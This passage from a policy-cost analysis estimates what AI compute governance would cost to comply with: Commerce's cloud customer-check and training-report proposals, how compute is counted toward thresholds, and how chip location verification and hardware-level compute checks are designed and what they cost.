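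The remaining difference between the low and high totals is about 8.6-fold, and nearly all of it comes from the estimated cost per firm. Divided among all the firms on the list, the low total is $11,065 per firm and the high total is $93,473. Two inputs account for most of this difference. Commerce assumed that a firm would open between 100 and 1,000 new foreign accounts a year, and that it would update its programme between one and three times.

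The low estimate is too low to be believable. It assumes that 20 of the 25 core providers would need to act and that each would open 100 new foreign accounts a year, or 2,000 accounts for the entire American cloud industry. Commerce itself noted that four large providers dominate the market, and those four must open far more than 2,000 between them. The high estimate is too high because it assumes 1,000 new foreign accounts for each of 1,837 firms, most of which probably don't sell cloud computing.

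Commerce went wrong by treating the number of firms and the number of accounts per firm as if they rose and fell together. If the rule covers only the giants, there are few firms with many accounts each. If it covers every small reseller, there are many firms with few. It is better to estimate the total number of accounts directly and to keep the two kinds of cost apart:

*yearly cost = firms × fixed cost per firm + new accounts × cost per check*

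Based on Commerce's own inputs, the fixed cost is $14,274 to $57,830 a year for a firm that does every task, and each check costs $39. Suppose there are 100 firms and 500,000 new foreign accounts (both numbers are invented). The total is then between $21 million and $25 million, so the high estimate is 1.2 times the low one instead of 634 times. Nobody outside the industry knows the two counts, but Commerce could have surveyed a sample of providers, which would have improved the estimate more than any amount of work on wages or discount rates.

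### Hours, training reports and the government's share

American law also requires agencies to estimate how many hours the paperwork they require will take. The Commerce Department estimated that firms would spend 245,229 hours learning about the rule, developing their programmes and checking customers, then 84,494 hours a year on updates and certificates. It estimated a further 127,328 hours for work on foreign resellers and reports.

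The first figure is about 897 firms multiplied by about 274 hours, and both numbers are midpoints between Commerce's low and high estimates. At $118 an hour, it comes to about $29 million. There is no particular reason to treat the midpoint of about 900 firms as the best guess of how many would have had to comply. The hours also treat customer checks as start-up work, although new customers arrive every year and Commerce's cost table lists checking them as an annual cost. Adding about 169,000 hours of checks to the yearly figure would roughly triple it.

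Commerce estimated that each report on AI training would take an average of 20 minutes, or $39 of a manager's time, so a provider with 50 reportable customers a year would spend about 17 hours on reports. That covers only the time to fill in a form, and the provider first has to find out that a customer is training a covered model. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group whose members include web hosts, data centres and cloud companies, objected that providers can't see what customers run on rented servers and would have to rely on customers to tell them.

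That objection is partly right. A provider knows how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, which rules out nearly all customers as trainers of very large models. But it doesn't necessarily know what the few remaining customers are doing, and the proposal left the technical definition of a covered model for later. Until Commerce published that definition, a cautious provider would have had to ask every large foreign customer about its work, and the cost would have depended mostly on the number of those conversations.

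Commerce put the government's own cost at $409,200, based on 500 notifications, two staff members for each, 10 hours of review per person and $102.30 an hour. Those numbers multiply to $1,023,000. Four hours of review would give the published figure, so either the 10 hours or the total is probably a mistake. The number of notifications is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the analysis, because all 1,837 firms in the high case would have to file a certificate every year. Reviewing those certificates, at 10 hours for each of two people, would cost $3.8 million a year.

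### The cost of certification

The proposal includes a rare official estimate of the cost of certification. Each year a provider would have had to certify that its programme was up to date and complied with the rule, and that it had recorded what happened whenever it couldn't verify a customer. Commerce expected a manager to spend 8 to 24 hours preparing the certification and a lawyer five hours reviewing it, which comes to between $1,729 and $3,617 per firm.

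This figure is a useful starting point for estimating the cost of the Chip Security Act, under which some American firms could certify that they still control their exported chips. But it covers only the certification itself, and the work needed to make the certification true costs much more. Commerce estimates that the yearly updates alone cost a firm $4,872 to $39,624.

The same would probably happen with chips. A hypothetical cloud company with 12 foreign sites might certify twice a year and need 20 hours per site each time to match its chips against its records. At the wage Commerce uses for managers, the counting would cost $56,640 a year, while the two certificates would cost $3,458 to $7,234 at Commerce's prices. If the company already counts its chips that often for its own purposes, the counting belongs in the baseline and only the certificates add cost. So two companies that sign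 identical statements could face costs that differ by a factor of ten.

Five hours of legal review may also be too low an estimate. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition pointed out that a provider could face civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation, and argued that vague standards would push firms to do more than the rule required. The time firms spend on that extra work is a cost of the rule even if nobody is fined.

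### Testing the industry's objections

The Coalition argued that Commerce had vastly underestimated the cost of the customer checks. It opposed the whole proposal, so its numbers deserve the same scrutiny as Commerce's.

The Coalition first objected to the number of firms, saying that the definition of a cloud product matched a different census category, computing infrastructure and web hosting, which has more than 17,000 firms. At Commerce's high cost per firm, they would spend about $1.6 billion a year. That is an upper limit rather than a forecast, because the category includes firms that only process data or host websites, and the Coalition itself argued that many such services should fall outside the rule. But the complaint shows that the total cost could exceed Commerce's "high" estimate.

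The Coalition also rightly said that a provider can't identify its foreign customers without checking everybody. The proposed text required "reasonable due diligence" on customers who claimed to be American, but Commerce counted only the accounts the rule would cover. If two-thirds of new customers are American (an invented share) and checking each one takes the same 20 minutes, the high estimate for customer checks rises from $72 million to about $215 million.

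It compared Commerce's figure of $39 for each customer identity check with what banks spend. A 2022 survey by Fenergo, a compliance-software company, found that banks spend between $500 and $4,500 on each check. If the number of accounts matched Commerce's high estimate, checks would cost $919 million a year at $500 each and $8.3 billion at $4,500 each.

Those bank reviews are a different kind of job, though. In the same survey, nearly all the banks had between 500 and 3,000 people working on customer identity, and most did 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month. A bank with 1,000 such staff and 3,000 reviews a month spends a third of one employee's working month on each review, which is far longer than a cloud provider would spend checking a student who rents a server for a weekend.

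Some cloud customers would need a check closer to a bank review. The rule called for providers to identify anyone who owned or controlled at least a quarter of a business customer, and the Coalition noted that ownership information is often secret and commercially valuable. If 5% of accounts needed a bank-style review and the rest took 20 minutes, the average check would cost between $62 and $262. The 5% is invented, but the true average is probably above $39 and well below $4,500.

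The strongest objection concerns the cost of setting up the system. Commerce allowed 80 hours of a manager's time, or $9,440, to develop an identity-checking programme. According to the Coalition, one member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of dedicated engineering work and more than $1 million. The company would have to hire a firm that verifies identity documents, rebuild its sign-up process and store sensitive records securely.

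One unnamed member's estimate is weak evidence for the exact amount, but Commerce clearly left something out, because a manager can't rebuild a sign-up system in two weeks. Spread over ten years at 7%, $1 million comes to about $142,000 a year, more than Commerce's high estimate for all seven tasks. Even if only the 20 core firms had to spend that much, the total would be $2.8 million a year, ten times Commerce's low figure.

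Some of Commerce's other assumptions pushed the estimate up. The proposal let a reseller agree with its supplier to adopt the supplier's programme instead of writing its own, and it let firms with good security apply for an exemption. Commerce ignored both options and assumed every firm would do everything itself. Multiplying $1 million by 1,837 would repeat that mistake on a larger scale.

Commerce's figures cover only American firms' costs. Foreign resellers would have had to run their own checks, but Commerce left those costs out because they fall on foreigners, so its figures are not the full economic cost. If 1,000 foreign resellers (an invented number) each spent as much as Commerce's low estimate for an American firm running the same programme, they would add $12 million a year. Commerce didn't estimate lost customers either. The Coalition expects people who value their privacy to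 move to foreign providers, but doesn't estimate how many would.

### From customer checks to export licences

Commerce doesn't appear to have finalised the proposal. AGORA's database entry, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 order behind the training reports, but the customer checks rested mainly on an older order from January 2021.

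Commerce has since turned to export controls to deal with cloud access. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to stop buyers from evading chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip speed that export rules use, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

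The labour-time method still applies, but with different inputs. A data-centre operator now has to find out who ultimately owns its larger customers and track how much computing power goes to the restricted group. It no longer has to verify the identity of every small foreign customer, so it makes fewer checks, but each takes longer. Bank reviews are therefore a better guide here than they were for the 2024 proposal.

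The rule could also create costs beyond paperwork. The threshold applies across "linked" data centres that share work as a single system, and Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves restricted customers from the rest. Splitting a cluster can leave chips idle in one part while customers wait for the other, and an estimate based only on staff hours would leave out that loss. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

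### Quarterly reports from the largest developers

Commerce's second proposal, published that September (Federal Register, 2024), called for far more information from far fewer firms. It covered anyone in the United States who used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, or who acquired a computing cluster that could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and had fast enough connections between its machines. Commerce thought between zero and 15 companies crossed those thresholds.

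Each quarter, a company would email Commerce its plans for the next six months. Commerce would then send questions about its training runs, its security, who held the finished model and how the model had performed in safety tests. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete reply and seven days to clarify anything still uncertain. After reporting an activity, it would have to keep filing for at least seven more quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new to report.

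Commerce estimated 5,000 hours a year for all the companies together and gave no dollar figure. With 15 companies, that averages 333 hours each, or about 83 hours a quarter. This is the lowest possible average. If only five companies crossed the thresholds, the average would be 1,000 hours a year. At the wages in the January proposal, the total cost for all the companies would be $590,000 a year if managers did all the work and $785,000 if lawyers did.

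CCIA, a trade association for computer and internet companies, said that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work, but it didn't offer its own estimate. It could well be right, because answers about security and safety tests would need engineers as well as lawyers, and executives would want to read such sensitive answers before they were submitted.

But even a tenfold underestimate would matter little. Each company would need fewer than two full-time employees, and all 15 together would spend $5.9 million a year at the manager's wage. In the Carnegie Endowment's model, a single 100-megawatt data centre earns more than that in a day. For companies of this size, leaked secrets and delayed training runs are more serious potential costs than the staff time.

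CCIA also wanted reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter. The work would fall by less than the number of reports, because much of it is describing new models, which doesn't depend on how often a company files. If a company spent 133 hours a year describing new models and 50 hours on each filing (an invented split of Commerce's 333 hours), filing twice a year instead of four times would cut the work by only 30%, to 233 hours. Filing once would take 183 hours. With less frequent reports, the government would also learn of some training runs months later.

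The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, raised another objection in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*. It argued that the rules would burden open-source projects more than companies, because these projects often have no clear owner who could file a report. The proposal covered any "organized group of persons", so this could happen, but it would be rare at a threshold of 10²⁶ operations because few informal groups can pay for that much computing power.

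The Center would rather base the duty on what a model can do than on how much computing power went into it. That might identify risky models better, but it would probably cost more. A developer can work out its compute from records it already keeps, while a performance threshold would require many developers to run tests just to learn whether the law applied to them.

In January 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey on the same subjects to companies it believed were developing large models. It could have checked its forecast by asking them how many hours their answers took. The September proposal mentions the survey but gives no such figure, so nobody has compared the forecast of 5,000 hours with an outcome. Any agency that runs a reporting scheme could make this comparison by adding one question about staff time to the form. It would also learn the number of firms from the first round of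 filings, which was by far the largest source of uncertainty in the January proposal.

### What counts as reportable compute

Developers rarely train a large model in a single run. They try out ideas on smaller models, abandon runs that go wrong, use older models to write training material ("synthetic data") and train the finished model further ("fine-tuning"). The rules on which of these activities to count affect the cost of reporting by changing how many firms must report and how long each report takes.

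The September proposal settled some of this. It defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and named fine-tuning as an example. It also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. Without that convention, two engineers could count the same run and get totals that differ by a factor of two.

The threshold applied to "any AI model training run", so five abandoned runs of 3 × 10²⁵ operations each would apparently not count, although together they exceed 10²⁶. Generating synthetic data with an existing model doesn't seem to count as training under the definition, because that model isn't learning. CCIA complained that the term "training run" was unclear, and asked for consistent guidance on counting and a list of activities firms could exclude.

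*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues for counting everything a developer spends on the way to the finished system, including abandoned branches and data preparation. Its main concern is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would let the developer leave out the compute that went into the teacher, while the European Commission's 2025 draft guidelines would count it.

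Casper and colleagues give the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 as an example. Its widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model whose outputs helped train V3.

An invented developer shows what is at stake near a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

| Activity | Operations | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |
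| Abandoned runs | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| **Total** | | **6.0 × 10²⁵** | **10.5 × 10²⁵** |

Under the narrow count, the developer is well below the threshold and has nothing to file. Under the wide count, it is just above the threshold and faces all 333 hours that Commerce expected a company to spend. A developer in this position also has a reason to spend time getting below the threshold, for instance by moving work into activities that don't count. That time is also a cost of the rule, even though it never appears in a report.

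For a developer far above the threshold, the definition affects only how much work it takes to count the compute. A wide count needn't take long if the developer can add up the output of a whole cluster over several months. It takes much longer if somebody has to sort that output into categories, as exemptions require. Casper and colleagues would exempt work whose only purpose is to make a model safer, as well as the compute behind freely available models and data. To prevent abuse, they would have developers file an itemised report that describes each activity and justifies each exemption.

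They acknowledge that strict accounting could become a burden, and would allow reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't available. This allowance matters most when a developer uses another company's model to produce its data, because the developer can't see how much computing power each answer took and would have to estimate it from the price it paid.

The same arithmetic applies to the European duty to document training compute. Suppose 20 developers each release three models a year and pay Commerce's wage for managers (the numbers of developers, models and hours here are invented). If a narrow count of compute takes 40 hours per model, the developers together spend $283,200 a year. If an itemised wide count takes 160 hours, they spend about $1.1 million. The extra $850,000 is small for an industry of this size, and it could be worth paying if the narrow count would let a developer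 hide most of its compute in a teacher model.

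## Estimating the cost of verifying where chips are

The cost of location checks is mainly servers and engineers, whereas reporting rules mostly take up managers' and lawyers' time. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated that a worldwide delay-based system would cost under $1 million over several years. A later IAPS estimate was $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers alone. Much of the difference comes from how many servers the system needs, which depends on how precisely it has to locate a chip.

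### From reply time to distance

Half the round trip gives the one-way time, and the speed of signals in fibre turns that into a distance:

*maximum distance in kilometres = one-way time in milliseconds × 200*

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* works through two cases with real network timings. In the first, a Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and a landmark in Osaka measures a one-way time of 4.665 milliseconds. This puts the chip within 933 kilometres of Osaka, which rules out China. In the second, the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, and the one-way time rises to 24.24 milliseconds. The chip could then be up to 4,848 kilometres from Osaka, so it could be in China and a regulator should investigate.

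The actual distances from Osaka are about 400 kilometres to Tokyo and 1,400 to Shanghai. The distance limits are much larger because internet traffic takes detours and waits in routers. A fast reply therefore shows that a chip is close enough to be in an allowed location, but a slow one proves very little, since a chip in Tokyo with a bad connection could produce the same reading as one in Shanghai.

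A poor connection can make the measured delay useless for locating a chip. IAPS found an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. By the formula, a 356-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 35,600 kilometres of the server, but no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart. Whoever runs the system has to pay for closer servers that get faster replies, or pay people to investigate slow replies.

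### What each step costs

A later implementation plan, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven professors and divides the work into steps. The costs below are invented, except for the price of a server, and are for a network that checks one million chips at 500 foreign sites.

**Landmark servers.** The operator can rent landmark servers from cloud companies. The servers need direct connections to the chip owners' internet providers, because a cloud company's private network can add delay. IAPS later put the price at about $25,000 a year per server, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, so 100 servers would cost $2.5 million a year.

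**Calibration.** The landmarks regularly ping each other across known distances to measure how delay relates to distance in each region, because this changes as networks change. The pinging is automated, but somebody has to maintain the software and interpret odd results. Four engineers at $240,000 each, the annual pay the Congressional Budget Office assumed for Commerce staff, would cost $960,000 a year.

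**Network changes at the customer's site.** Firewalls normally block messages from unknown servers, so each site has to allow messages from the landmarks, and its security team will want a justification. At 60 hours per site and $120 an hour, the one-time cost for 500 sites would be $3.6 million, or $878,000 a year when spread over five years at a 7% discount rate.

**Identity keys.** Each chip needs a secret key and a certificate from the factory. Most AI chips can't run the whole exchange themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same server relays the messages. The chip designer must ensure that this processor can't copy the key. Ten engineers working on this for a year would cost $2.4 million, or $585,000 a year over five years.

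Checking chips daily instead of monthly barely raises the cost. A landmark typically sends about 20 pings in a row and keeps the fastest time. If five landmarks checked each chip daily, that would take 100 million pings a day. At one kilobyte each, that is one gigabyte a day for each of the 100 servers, which costs almost nothing.

**Investigating suspicious readings.** The plan recommends comparing readings over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the pattern persists. Analysts would then trace the route the messages took and ask the internet provider about it. One reading per site per day, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, would produce 1,825 false alarms a year. If errors were independent, waiting for three in a row would eliminate nearly all of them. But a damaged cable can slow a site's replies for weeks, so some false alarms would persist through repeated readings. If 400 a year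 persisted and each took 25 hours to investigate at $115 an hour, the annual cost would be $1.15 million.

| Item | One-off cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark servers | | $2,500,000 |
| Calibration | | $960,000 |
| Network changes at sites | $3,600,000 | $878,000 |
| Identity keys and firmware | $2,400,000 | $585,000 |
| Repeated measurement | | Close to zero |
| Investigating suspicious readings | | $1,150,000 |
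| **Total** | | **$6,073,000** |

That is about $6 per chip per year, for chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. The servers make up only 41% of the total, so an estimate that counts only the servers could easily be too low by half.

### Why borders need more landmarks

A landmark can show that a chip is outside forbidden territory only if the whole circle around the landmark is outside it too. IAPS's hardest example is Gdansk in Poland, about 100 kilometres from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. Even with a landmark in Gdansk, the one-way time would have to be below half a millisecond to rule out Kaliningrad. In the Osaka example, detours and routers added about 2.7 milliseconds to the travel time over a straight fibre, which alone widens the circle by more than 500 kilometres.

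A site near a border needs a landmark server in the same city with a very direct connection. IAPS thinks a handful of landmarks would be enough for all of South America or Africa, which are far from the restricted countries, while in East Asia one landmark might cover only a single metropolitan area.

Locating chips more precisely quickly becomes more expensive because a circle's area grows with the square of its radius. Covering a million square kilometres takes at least 8 circles with a radius of 200 kilometres, 32 at 100 kilometres, or 127 at 50 kilometres. Real networks need fewer, since they only have to cover places with data centres.

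The implementation plan cites two published tests. Kohls and Diaz located machines in Europe to within about 100 kilometres using 80 landmarks, which they drew from a network of 3,500 nodes. Sheng and colleagues achieved similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks. At $25,000 per server a year, the European network would cost $2 million a year and the American one $11.25 million. Europe and the United States are about the same size, so the difference probably reflects the methods and networks more than the area. The 100-kilometre figure for Europe is a median error, so half of the estimates were less accurate. That precision would be enough for a chip in Madrid but not for one in Gdansk, which is close to the Russian region of Kaliningrad.

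Better calibration is a cheaper way to shrink the circles, but it makes cheating easier. The plan calibrates with a curve that about 95% of past measurements fall below, instead of the physical speed limit. A smuggler could exceed that curve by renting "dark fibre", a private line without the usual detours. IAPS guesses that such a line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Even the higher price comes to only $1.4 million a year, while 10,000 smuggled chips would be worth $400 million at an illustrative $40,000 each.

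Under the plain 200-kilometre rule, dark fibre can't make a chip look closer than it is. Radio and laser links can, because their signals travel at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond. Using that speed in the formula would prevent this, but the limit would then be 1,400 kilometres even for the chip that really is in Tokyo, which is far enough to reach China. IAPS suspects that more than half of the chips that are where their owners say they are might fail a test that strict.

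Other designs avoid some of these servers. The implementation plan suggests adding satellite positioning with signed signals at sites near borders, though the owner would have to install an antenna. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that check whether they are still near their neighbours, so a thief would have to move the whole group together to avoid detection. This check wouldn't show where the group is, and a smuggler who diverts a complete cluster might well be able to keep it together.

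### The under-$1 million estimate

IAPS based its 2024 estimate on "several dozen" landmarks at most. According to a footnote, each landmark server costs $1,500 to $3,000 to set up, then $2,000 to $6,500 a year in data-centre fees and maintenance. IAPS calls these calculations "extremely tentative". Multiplying the prices by 36 and 60 servers gives the following totals.

| Servers | Years | Low total | High total |
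|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 3 | $270,000 | $810,000 |
| 36 | 5 | $414,000 | $1,278,000 |
| 60 | 3 | $450,000 | $1,350,000 |
| 60 | 5 | $690,000 | $2,130,000 |

The estimate is reasonable for a small network of cheap servers over a few years, although three of the four totals exceed $1 million at the high prices. It is a poor estimate of the full economic cost because the footnote leaves out the engineering labor needed to write the firmware, calibrate the network and change the firewalls at customers' sites. It also omits the cost of false alarms, and IAPS did not specify who would do the checking.

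The costs of support and appeals are missing too. Someone has to help when a software update stops a chip from replying, and a customer whose chips wrongly appear to be in China will want to contest that before losing access to new ones. If 50 customers appeal each year and each appeal takes 40 hours of a lawyer's time, at the $157 an hour that Commerce used in its 2024 cloud proposal, the appeals would cost $314,000 a year. That is more than the highest yearly upkeep for 36 servers.

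The figure has also changed meaning as people have repeated it. Transformer reports an estimate from IAPS researchers that the *firmware update* might cost less than $1 million, and CSIS gives the same amount for the same item. If both trace back to the 2024 report, they have applied its estimate for servers to firmware. Analysts who then add the cost of a server network would count the servers twice and leave out the cost of programming the firmware.

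Some separate evidence suggests that basic firmware would be cheap. Engineers have demonstrated a location check on Nvidia's H100 chip using off-the-shelf software and landmarks on rented Google servers. A small team of generalist programmers built the prototype in a few weeks, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act: A Bipartisan Solution to Chip Smuggling*, which supports the bill. Four programmers working for six weeks at $120 an hour would cost about $115,000. A finished product would cost more because it would have to work with every customer's set-up and resist attempts to break it.

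Tamper resistance is the hardest item to price. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, compared three places to put the code that signs a chip's replies. According to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, CSET found that ordinary software is the cheapest and least secure, while dedicated hardware is the most secure but can't protect chips already in use. CSET recommended firmware as a compromise. R Street, which is critical of the Chip Security Act, objects that this opens a new network path into the part of the chip meant to protect secrets. Closing off that risk would take security reviews and further updates for as long as the chips are in service, which IAPS's $1 million doesn't cover.

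### Newer estimates

IAPS's later estimate, as Transformer reports it, is 100 to 500 servers. Each costs roughly four to twelve times as much per year to run as IAPS assumed in 2024, and the network needs more of them, so the estimated total rose from $1 million over several years to as much as $12.5 million a year. The higher figure isn't necessarily the better estimate. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites research that fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide, and notes that a network aimed only at smuggling routes could be smaller and cheaper.

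The most thorough recent assessment is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They conclude that the government could deploy location verification at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". R Street reports their range as 39 to 500 landmarks. At IAPS's later price per server, a network of that size would cost $975,000 to $12.5 million a year. Even the smallest network would therefore cost about as much in one year as IAPS's 2024 system would in several.

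In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise told Tavenner that the team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks. Because this held in every scenario, it doesn't depend on any single guess about prices or smuggling. But the scenarios share one model, so any cost the model leaves out would be missing from all of them. CSET also thinks the "significant shortcomings" of location checks have received too little attention.

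One of those shortcomings directly affects the cost. Avellar (2026) points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that delay-based checks show little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Smugglers usually divert chips in transit and can then keep them from responding. The operator would notice, but legitimately held chips also stop responding when they break or sit in storage as spares. If 2% of a million chips were offline at any time, the operator would have 20,000 unresponsive chips to account for. Owners could report repairs and resales in advance, which would reduce the investigations but add paperwork.

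Avellar nevertheless rates the cost as relatively low and recommends delay-based checks as a first screen, followed by video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. The screen saves the government money only if it produces few enough alarms to follow up. According to Avellar, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security already struggles with a small budget and outdated technology. A cheap system that produces many weak leads could therefore leave its staff less time for strong ones.

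CSET recommends that a certified third party run the landmark servers to avoid conflicts of interest. But companies that want this work have a reason to make it look easy. GeoComply, which sells location verification, urges Congress in its white paper *The Chip Security Act* (2026) to pass the bill and build on "existing location verification technology". GeoComply's experience is useful evidence that such checks can work commercially, but an analyst should still ask for a binding quote that includes customer support and the handling of false alarms, and compare it with a rival's quote.

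### Is it feasible?

Nvidia is a member of the Semiconductor Industry Association, which called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor of the legislation, says Nvidia privately disagreed. He told MIT Technology Review on 12 November that Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's summary of the article.

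Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection isn't neutral, but it is consistent with other public information. According to AI Frontiers, Nvidia had acknowledged by May 2025 that it could develop a system to send limited information about a chip's location. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that the update wouldn't be much work. These statements and a working H100 prototype strongly suggest that a basic check is feasible.

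The association has a better case against a secure system for every covered chip. R Street notes that some export-controlled chips lack the secure hardware that CSET's design relies on, and nobody has tested landmarks against determined smugglers on a global scale. In July 2025, industry groups asked Congress for a full technical review before it legislated. Such a review could be worth its cost if it found a flaw before a million chips had the firmware, though smuggling would continue during the review.

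A feasibility problem would probably raise costs without stopping exports. The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, which Rehman quotes, limits Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. If some chips can't answer pings securely, Commerce could accept another mechanism the Act allows, and its cost would replace the cost of pinging for those chips.

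### What Fleet Intelligence does to the cost

Nvidia already has a product, Fleet Intelligence, that does part of what is needed to verify where chips are. Data-centre operators install this small program on their servers. It sends information about power use, temperature and faults to Nvidia's cloud service, and it collects signed measurements from each chip, which Nvidia compares with the expected values. The program can't change anything on the server, and its code is public. Nvidia offers it free to owners, operators and cloud tenants.

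Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool covered more than 100,000 chips on 30 November 2026, when the company announced that foreign neoclouds would have to use it. For comparison, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia also promised to keep checking chips in person at customers' sites. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) expects the changes to matter particularly to Nvidia's partners in Malaysia and Singapore.

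Nvidia's announcement left out much of what an analyst needs. It gave no start date, list of covered chips or penalty for refusing (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026). The program is free, but customers still spend time installing it and reviewing its security, and Nvidia pays to run the service.

An existing product lowers the extra cost of a mandate if it already covers some of the required work. In the invented network that costs $6,073,000 a year, 300 of the 500 sites might run Fleet Intelligence anyway. Those sites would have already installed an Nvidia program and approved its outside connection, so letting the landmarks through would take each of them 10 hours instead of 60. That would save $439,000 a year. If Nvidia could also reuse half of the engineering for identity keys, it would save another $293,000 a year. Together,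 these savings would cut the mandate's extra cost by 12%, to about $5.3 million a year.

The saving is small because Fleet Intelligence does not reduce the two largest costs, the landmark servers and the investigations. Nvidia's technical description includes signed checks of a chip's identity and firmware but no timed replies from landmarks. The signature shows that a chip is genuine, but its reported location seems to depend on what the customer has told Nvidia about the site.

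If Commerce accepted Fleet Intelligence as it stands, the mandate would be far cheaper. The 300 sites would have almost nothing to add, and the other 200 could install the program in 60 hours each, at a total cost of $1.44 million, or $351,000 a year over five years. But Commerce would get weaker evidence, because a dishonest operator could register a chip in Malaysia and run it somewhere else.

Some chips would cost just as much to verify either way. Nvidia supports signed checks only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 belongs to the older Hopper generation, but the prototype location check ran on one, so the lack of support may be due more to Nvidia's product than to the chip. The new requirement also brings no saving for chips from other designers or for foreign buyers that aren't neoclouds.

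It is harder to decide what belongs in the baseline. Fleet Intelligence probably does, because operators have their own reasons to want warnings about overheating and broken chips. Nvidia's decision to make it compulsory may not, because it came three days before chief executive Jensen Huang was due to testify in the Senate and may have been a response to political pressure. If only 100 of the 300 sites would have installed the program without that pressure, the saving on site changes drops from $439,000 to $146,000 a year. The time the other 200 sites spend on installation is then a cost of the bill, even if they finish before it becomes law.

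The best evidence on voluntary use is the number of sites that ran Fleet Intelligence before the announcement, which Nvidia could publish. Even that number might overstate voluntary use. Earlier in November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, so some may have signed up mainly to keep their supply of chips.

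## Estimating the cost of proving what chips have computed

A location check shows roughly where a chip is, but a chip in the right building could still be training an undeclared model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and found that the European Union, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical check on the compute that developers report.

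Such a check could work in four ways.

| Approach | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Protected execution | The chip encrypts its work and signs a record of the software it loaded | Lost output |
| On-chip metering | Circuits inside the chip count its operations | Design, chip area and testing |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips, and a trusted cluster compares it with the declared work | Extra hardware and redesigned connections |
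| Rerunning a sample | A verifier repeats randomly chosen pieces of the declared work | Duplicate compute, and making the work repeatable |

A developer could leave a training run out of its declarations, so the verifier has to check the declared work and also compare its total with what the chips could have done. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls this "compute accounting".

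Declared jobs have to account for nearly all the chip-hours available. One million chips provide 730 million chip-hours a month, so if declared jobs account for 95% of that, 36.5 million chip-hours are unaccounted for. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and at 40% of that speed those hours would be enough for 5 × 10²⁵ operations, five times the European Union's notification threshold. A measure therefore has to cover nearly every chip, so any cost per chip applies to nearly the whole fleet.

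### The cost function

One formula covers all four approaches:

*yearly cost = development + chips × (added hardware + operation) + overhead × yearly value of the fleet's compute*

Development and added hardware are annualised costs, and overhead is the share of useful output that the chips lose.

One million chips at an illustrative $25,000 each cost $25 billion. If their owners write them off over five years, the fleet's compute is worth $5 billion a year, and a measure that takes 1% of its output costs $50 million a year. The same measure might also cost $50 million to develop, plus $20 per chip for hardware and $5 per chip a year to operate (all invented figures). Over five years, that averages $10 million a year for development, $4 million for hardware and $5 million for operation, so the lost output costs more than twice as much as everything else combined.

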